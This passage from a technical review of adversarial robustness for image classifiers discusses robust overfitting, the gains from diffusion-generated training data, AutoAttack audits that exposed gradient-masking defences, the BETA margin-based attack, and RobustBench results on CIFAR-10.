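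With early stopping, plain PGD training also matched TRADES, a newer method that balances clean and robust accuracy. The errors were 42.3% for PGD training and 43.4% for TRADES. Much of the apparent progress in training methods had come from stopping at a good time.

Overfitting makes Liu and colleagues' results harder to interpret. They tested their single CIFAR-10 networks after all 200 epochs, when overfitting can be severe, so raising ε gradually may have helped partly by reducing overfitting. Rice and colleagues' network lost 8.2 points on CIFAR-10, several times what the gradual increase, EntropySGD or ENGM gained there.

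*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) looked at test images that a network classified robustly at its best epoch but not at the end of training. The final network still got most of them right without an attack, but almost none under an attack at the full ε. The paper suggests that the network had memorised noise in the training images, which an attacker could exploit.

A low training loss doesn't have to lead to poor robustness. Shi, Liu and Cao (2024), in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize*, proved that, for well-separated data and under some further conditions, large networks exist with almost no robust training error and good robustness on new images. The proof constructs such networks but doesn't show that gradient descent finds them. The result suggests that optimisers like EntropySGD could help by finding a different solution, even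 if they don't reduce the training loss further.

### What more data changes

The cause of robust overfitting is still debated, but *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) describes a widely held belief that it happens because training sets are too small. This belief has some theoretical support, as *Does Order Matter* (2026) cites proofs that robust learning can require far more labelled examples than ordinary learning, even for simple data.

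Rice and colleagues added 500,000 images labelled by an ordinary classifier to the training set. With early stopping, robust error fell to 40.2%, the only large improvement they found over early stopping alone. Without early stopping, the error averaged 47.1% and fluctuated widely from epoch to epoch.

Researchers now generate the extra images with a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into pictures. The standard recipe trains this model without additional real data. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) compares results on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255.

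| Network | Generated images | Epochs | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide residual, 34 layers | None | 200 | 55.27% |
| Wide residual, 28 layers | 1 million | 400 | 63.35% |
| Wide residual, 28 layers | 1 million | 800 | 63.96% |
| Wide residual, 28 layers | 20 million | 2,400 | 67.31% |
| Wide residual, 70 layers | 50 million | 2,000 | 70.69% |
| Vision transformer | 50 million | 2,000 | 71.31% |

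The recipe still uses 10-step PGD, so a better attack can't explain the 16-point improvement. Larger networks and longer training contributed to it, but the first million images came with a gain of 8 points on a slightly smaller network, while doubling the epochs added only 0.6 points. Huang and colleagues also trained the classifier to match the diffusion model's internal features, which raised the transformer's accuracy to 72.03%.

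Much of the error that remained after ordinary PGD training on CIFAR-10 therefore came from too little data, and even a perfect attack and optimiser would not have removed it. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) supports this with certified accuracy, which counts only images with a proof of robustness and so doesn't depend on an attack. It found that generated images mostly closed the gap between training and test accuracy on this measure too.

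More data probably won't bring robust accuracy to 100%. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes a scaling study of CIFAR-10 in which robust accuracy levels off near 90%, partly because some of the attacked images also fool people.

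## Audits of finished models with stronger attacks

Exact verification can't yet handle the large networks with the best robust accuracies. Researchers instead audit these networks by running stronger attacks than the original tests used and counting the images the networks still classify correctly. A successful attack proves a weakness, because anyone can feed the perturbed image to the network and see the wrong answer. An audit can't prove that a network is robust, though, because a better attack may succeed where earlier ones failed.

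### Defences that hid their gradients

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner audited nine defences accepted in 2018 by ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Seven relied on gradient masking. The auditors broke six of these completely and the seventh partly.

One of the six was thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A small change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient doesn't help an attacker. The designers wrote a version of PGD for the encoded pixels and used it in training and testing. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, or about 8/255, they measured 80% robust accuracy.

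In their own tests, perturbations computed on a different network lowered the accuracy to 67%. This was a warning sign, because an attacker with access to the network's own gradients should do at least as well as one without. Athalye and colleagues kept the real encoding when computing the network's output but replaced it with a smooth ramp when computing gradients. Accuracy fell to 30%, well below the 47% they give for Mądry and colleagues' network, which has no encoding. Athalye and colleagues blame the weak attack used in training for leaving the network less robust than ordinary PGD training would have. The same attack then overstated the network's robustness by 50 points.

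Other warning signs of gradient masking include a one-step attack that beats a many-step one, random sampling that finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none, and an attack that keeps failing when the allowed perturbation is very large. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network had shown the last of these under the ℓ2 limit. Athalye and colleagues saw no evidence of masking in PGD training on CIFAR-10, and their attacks did not contradict the accuracy that Mądry and colleagues had reported.

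### AutoAttack

Athalye and colleagues had to design attacks for particular defences, which takes skill and time. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a set of four attacks whose settings stay the same for every network. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

Two of the attacks are versions of Auto-PGD (APGD), a form of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. The step size starts at 2ε. At preset checkpoints, APGD halves it if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled. After each halving, APGD continues from the best perturbation found so far.

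One version of APGD maximises cross-entropy. The other uses the difference of logits ratio, or DLR, which Croce and Hein designed to avoid a weakness of cross-entropy. Write z for the network's raw class scores, with z_y for the true class and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ for the highest and third-highest scores. Then

DLR = −(z_y − highest score of a wrong class) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

DLR is positive only if the network makes a mistake. If the scores are 5, 3 and 1 and the first class is the true one, DLR is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying all the scores by 100 changes neither the network's answer nor the DLR. But it brings the true class's probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient of the cross-entropy to zero, and PGD gets stuck. AutoAttack uses a variant of DLR that targets up to nine wrong classes, one at a time.

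The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, is a random search that uses the network's scores but not its gradients.

Croce and Hein tested 49 networks from recent papers with AutoAttack. For all but one, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported, and the drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13. The table shows some results. All the CIFAR-10 networks use ε = 8/255 and the MNIST networks use ε = 0.3.

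| Network | Reported | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | Square Attack | All four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD (Mądry and colleagues) | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD with early stopping (Rice and colleagues) | 58% | 57.00% | 53.43% | 61.37% | 53.42% |
| CIFAR-10, random-start FGSM (Wong and colleagues) | 46.06% | 45.90% | 43.22% | 53.32% | 43.21% |
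| CIFAR-10, the defence with the largest drop | 66.9% | 69.62% | 29.73% | 66.77% | 26.93% |
| CIFAR-10, a defence that fell to zero | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| MNIST, PGD (Mądry and colleagues) | 89.62% | 90.57% | 90.57% | 88.56% | 88.50% |
| MNIST, random-start FGSM (Wong and colleagues) | 88.77% | 86.68% | 86.34% | 83.07% | 82.93% |

Networks with a random component did no better. AutoAttack averaged 20 gradients before each step, which removes much of the randomness, and lowered accuracy to more than 10 points below the reported figure in seven of nine tests. One of these defences included adversarial training, and its accuracy fell from 52.8% to 26.3%.

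### What a small drop says about PGD

Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network lost only 3 points of robust accuracy under AutoAttack. It classifies 87.14% of clean images correctly, and AutoAttack fooled it on 43.1% of all test images. The original test had missed 3 of those 43.1 points, or about 7% of the images known to be vulnerable. The original tests also missed about 7% for the network trained with random-start FGSM and about 14% for the one trained with PGD and early stopping.

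These networks were a hard test for PGD because training had already removed many of the adversarial examples that PGD finds easily, so the remaining ones should tend to be those it misses. Since the stronger attacks found few additional adversarial examples, PGD probably approximated the worst case well on Mądry and colleagues' finished network. However, the seven-step attack used in training is weaker than the attack in the original test, and both attacks could have missed more adversarial examples earlier in training.

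Three of AutoAttack's four attacks also rely on gradients, but Square Attack doesn't. On the CIFAR-10 networks trained with PGD, it was much less effective than the others, so its failure to find adversarial examples is only weak evidence that there are no isolated maxima that gradient attacks miss. On MNIST, it was the most effective single attack for eight of the nine networks and tied for the ninth. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network kept 90.57% accuracy under both versions of APGD, about 2 points more than under Square Attack. The difference is probably because the network's first layer zeroes out dark pixels and their gradients.

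For the early-stopped CIFAR-10 network, most of the drop came from changing the loss. APGD with cross-entropy lowered accuracy only from 58% to 57.00%, while APGD with targeted DLR lowered it to 53.43%. Croce and Hein found the same pattern across 43 networks. The best fixed-step PGD with cross-entropy left an average accuracy of 54.84%. Switching to APGD lowered this to 54.00%, but keeping the fixed steps and switching to DLR lowered it to 50.47%.

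### When the highest loss is harmless

Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, argue that cross-entropy is the wrong objective for an attacker, even one who can maximise it perfectly. The trainer uses cross-entropy as a surrogate loss, an upper bound on the number of errors, so minimising it also limits the errors. But an attacker can raise this bound without causing any errors.

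Their example has K classes, and its numbers are easy to work out for K = 10 and a margin of 0.01. Suppose an attacker can choose between two perturbations:

- The first gives the true class a probability of 0.11, one wrong class 0.09 and the other eight 0.10 each. The network is still right, and the loss is −ln 0.11 = 2.21.
- The second gives the true class 0.49, one wrong class 0.51 and the others nothing. The network is wrong, and the loss is −ln 0.49 = 0.71.

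When a harmless perturbation has a higher cross-entropy loss than one that causes a mistake, an attack that maximises cross-entropy picks the harmless one. Training then lowers the loss on that perturbation instead of on the one that causes the mistake.

This can happen only within a certain range of losses. With K classes, a loss above ln K means the true class has a probability below 1/K, so some other class has more and the network is wrong. The network is right whenever the loss is below ln 2, because the true class then has more than half the probability. Cross-entropy leaves the outcome ambiguous only between these two values, a range that starts at 0.69 and ends at 2.30 for ten classes or 4.61 for a hundred. Robey and colleagues write that the loss can be arbitrarily large without a mistake, but this requires an unlimited number of classes. With two classes the range disappears, so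 the linear classifier in the first section didn't have this problem.

With three classes, the perturbation that maximizes cross-entropy can leave the prediction correct even when another allowed perturbation would change it. This can happen even with a linear classifier. In another of Robey and colleagues' examples, the input has two coordinates, the class scores are −x₂, −x₁ and x₁, and the attacker can move the input x = (0, −1) by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.8. The first class is the true one. Cross-entropy is highest at (0, −0.2), where it is 0.97, but the scores there are 0.2, 0 and 0, so the classifier is still right. At about (0.57, −0.43), the scores are 0.43, −0.57 and 0.57, so the classifier wrongly picks the third class, although the loss is only 0.92. The loss is higher at the first point because both wrong classes gain on the true one, whereas at the second point only the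 third class does.

The effect also depends on the network's confidence. Multiplying all three scores by 10 doesn't change any predictions, but the loss becomes 0.24 at the harmless point and 1.55 at the harmful one, so maximizing cross-entropy now selects the harmful perturbation. When scores are large, cross-entropy behaves like the gap between the true class's score and the highest score among the other classes, until the scores are so large that the gradient vanishes.

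### How many mistakes cross-entropy misses

The examples don't show how often an attacker has such a choice on real networks. In *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026) attacked robust networks with different losses. On the 70-layer wide residual network trained on 50 million generated images, APGD left accuracy at 73.48% with cross-entropy, 71.61% with DLR and 70.73% with targeted DLR. Cross-entropy missed about 12% of the vulnerable images that the targeted attack found. For the same design on CIFAR-100, it missed about 17%. This fits Robey and colleagues' argument, since more classes should make the problem worse, but the two datasets also differ in other ways.

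Part of the difference comes from where the search starts. Al-Najjar and Jelasity kept DLR as the main objective but changed the first few steps, which lowered accuracy from 71.61% to 70.74%. This single search was about as effective as the full targeted attack and took a seventh of the time. So some misses occur because the search fails to find a higher maximum. Comparing the cross-entropy of the harmless and harmful perturbations on each missed image would show how many are due to the loss itself.

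### Different objectives for attack and training

Robey and colleagues' remedy is to give the attacker a different objective. For each wrong class j, they define the negative margin

M_j = z_j − z_y

which is positive when class j beats the true class. They prove that maximising M_j over all wrong classes and all allowed perturbations settles whether a mistake is possible. If the maximum is positive, its perturbation is an adversarial example. If it is negative, none exists.

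Their attack, BETA (for "best targeted attack"), searches for this maximum with gradients. BETA adversarial training uses it as follows:

1. For every wrong class j, take a fixed number of gradient steps that raise M_j, returning to the perturbation set after each one.
2. Keep the perturbation with the largest M_j.
3. Take a descent step on the cross-entropy at that perturbation.

The attacker and the trainer now optimise different quantities, so the game is no longer zero-sum. BETA removes the mismatch between the loss and the errors, but the proof requires the global maximum of M_j, which is generally non-concave for a neural network. BETA can therefore miss the worst perturbation for the same reason as PGD, so the guarantee doesn't apply to the algorithm.

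With 30 steps and no restarts, BETA came within 0.03 to 0.17 points of AutoAttack on nine leading CIFAR-10 networks and ran about five times faster. But APGD with targeted DLR, also limited to 30 steps, did at least as well as BETA on all nine. Robey and colleagues' objection applies mainly to cross-entropy attacks, including the ones most researchers use for training. It does little to undermine AutoAttack's results, because AutoAttack already included a margin-like loss aimed at individual classes.

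The table shows Robey and colleagues' results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. MART, like TRADES, modifies the training loss. "Best" is the version that early stopping selects, and "last" is the version at the end of training.

| Training method | Clean, best | 40-step PGD, best | 40-step PGD, last | APGD, best | APGD, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.71% | 45.91% | 39.45% | 44.36% | 42.62% |
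| TRADES, 10 steps | 81.64% | 47.76% | 42.92% | 43.34% | 41.33% |
| MART, 10 steps | 78.80% | 48.41% | 41.55% | 45.00% | 42.90% |
| BETA, 5 steps | 87.02% | 43.94% | 42.56% | 41.44% | 41.02% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.37% | 45.22% | 45.00% | 44.32% | 44.12% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.11% | 49.20% | 48.70% | 45.27% | 45.25% |

With early stopping, 10-step PGD and BETA training reach almost the same accuracy under APGD, at 44.36% and 44.32%. BETA with 20 steps gains 0.9 points. With ten classes, BETA runs nine searches per image, while PGD runs one. If misdirected attacks were a major reason for the remaining errors, correcting the objective should have helped more.

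*Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues, 2020) introduced an attack that combines a margin loss with a term that smooths the loss surface at the start of the attack and then fades out. This stronger attack improved multi-step adversarial training only marginally, but it helped much more in one-step training, where the attack depends entirely on the first gradient.

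### Does the new objective end robust overfitting?

Robey and colleagues also found that BETA training barely loses robustness late in training. They conclude that robust overfitting comes from using the wrong surrogate loss and that the correct formulation is enough to solve it. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats the result.

Under 40-step PGD, accuracy fell 6.5 points between the best and last versions of the PGD-trained network, but only 0.2 points for the network trained with 10-step BETA. Under APGD, the PGD-trained network's drop was 1.7 points. APGD should be the stronger attack, yet the last PGD-trained network had 42.62% accuracy under APGD and 39.45% under 40-step PGD. A network's robust accuracy can't be higher than its accuracy under any one attack, so 39.45% is the better estimate, and the APGD results understate the overfitting.

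The effect of BETA training is therefore probably real, but the explanation that it fixes a mismatch between cross-entropy and classification errors is less convincing. Such a mismatch should also cause problems on training images, whereas robust overfitting appears only on new ones. Adding training images also reduces robust overfitting without changing the attack's objective. BETA changes both the loss and the number of attacks per image, and either change could act as a regulariser. Training with a single margin attack per image, and separately with nine targeted cross-entropy attacks per image, would show which change matters.

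Early stopping already recovers most of the lost robustness, so the main practical benefit of BETA training is that the researcher doesn't have to choose when to stop.

### The best robust accuracy in 2026

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks robust image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) analysed the leaderboard's 98 CIFAR-10 networks for ε = 8/255. The most robust network correctly classifies 93.6% of clean images and 75.28% of attacked images. The average accuracy on attacked images across all 98 networks is 53.44%.

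Robustness still comes with lower accuracy on clean images. The 98 networks average 12.0 points below the best ordinary classifier, which reaches 99.5%. The gap is 7.6 points when Bunzel compares them with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design.

The record robust accuracy comes from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), which modified an already trained network. Before each activation function, the method replaces values close to a channel's average with the average itself, so small changes within that band have no effect. This raised robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.05 points.

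The band also has a gradient of zero, and Amini and colleagues acknowledge that their method masks gradients. They found that the improvement held against attacks that don't use gradients, and that an attack designed for the method reduced it only slightly. These results are reassuring, but any audit of the method could still have missed a better attack.

The overall result holds without this method. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) reached 74.97% without such a modification, using a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. This differs from the record by 31 of the 10,000 test images.

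*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) introduced the unmodified network behind the record. The table lists it with some of the other main advances since 2018, all measured with AutoAttack.

| Network | Main change | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | Seven-step PGD training | 44.04% |
| Rice and colleagues | Early stopping | 53.42% |
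| Carmon and colleagues (2019) | Additional images | 59.53% |
| Wide residual, 70 layers | 50 million generated images | 70.69% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 300 million generated images, larger network | 73.71% |
| Wu and colleagues | Vision transformer, 10,000 epochs | 74.97% |
| Amini and colleagues | Modification after training | 75.28% |

The rows differ in several ways, so we can't tell exactly how much each difference contributed to the gains. Wu and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by training the same transformer for 1,000 epochs with different mixtures of original and generated images. Accuracy under 40-step PGD was 56.85% with only the original images and 73.77% when 90% were generated. They didn't use early stopping, so some of this 17-point gain probably comes from avoiding robust overfitting.

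Increasing model size or training time alone improved accuracy less than increasing both. Under AutoAttack, a larger transformer raised accuracy from 71.31% to 72.17%, and training the smaller one for three times as long raised it to 72.52%. The larger transformer reached 74.97% after five times as many epochs.

Changing the training loss has made little difference. Bartoldson and colleagues use TRADES, as do Wu and colleagues, but PGD training can match it when stopped early. Varying the balance between clean and robust accuracy in TRADES changed Wu and colleagues' result by at most 0.6 points. The training attack has hardly changed either. It now takes 10 steps instead of the seven that Mądry and colleagues used. Better attacks have mainly exposed inflated scores.

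### What the remaining errors imply about convergence

Some of the remaining errors may be impossible to remove. Bartoldson and colleagues, who predicted the ceiling of about 90% described in the previous section, also took attacked images that had fooled their best network and showed them to people. From this small study, they estimated that about 10% of all attacked images no longer fit their original label. If so, up to 10 of the 25 points of remaining error come from test images with labels that no longer fit.

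The other errors occur mostly on new images. Before applying their method to the 70-layer network in the table, Amini and colleagues attacked it with APGD on cross-entropy. Its accuracy under this attack was 94.69% on CIFAR-10's training images and 73.45% on test images. If the attack misses the same share of vulnerable images in both sets, the network's true robust accuracy on the training images is still about 94%. If a bad local minimum had kept the network from fitting its training images, this figure would be much lower.

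But the 50,000 original images are only a small part of this network's training data. Over 2,000 epochs, with four generated images for every original, it trained on each original image about 400 times and on each generated image less than twice on average. The 94.69% could therefore partly reflect memorisation. Robust accuracy on the generated images would better measure how well training minimised the whole objective. If it were close to the test accuracy, much of the training loss would remain, and the parameter updates could still be part of the cause.

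Wu and colleagues found that the choice of optimiser can matter at this scale. Their smaller transformer reached 94.35% clean accuracy with the Lion optimiser, but only 75.06% with ordinary stochastic gradient descent. For a wide residual network, the choice made almost no difference to robust accuracy (67.42% against 67.31%). They took the learning rate for gradient descent from earlier work on residual networks, so poor tuning may explain the transformer's lower accuracy. The gains from longer training also suggest that the shorter runs stopped before reaching the best robustness their design allowed.

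Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on datasets of many sizes and fitted a formula to the loss under attack:

loss = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. B and E also depend on the quality of the generated images. The first two terms shrink as networks and datasets grow, while E remains. According to the fit, matching people would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations even with perfect images, roughly a billion times as many as Bartoldson and colleagues used for their best network. That is a very long extrapolation, and it assumes that the training method stays the same.

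The fit doesn't separate the sources of E. Mislabelled attacked images contribute to it, but so would any shortfall from PGD or the optimiser that persists at every scale. Repeating some of the runs with a stronger attack or a different optimiser, and refitting the formula, would show whether E falls.
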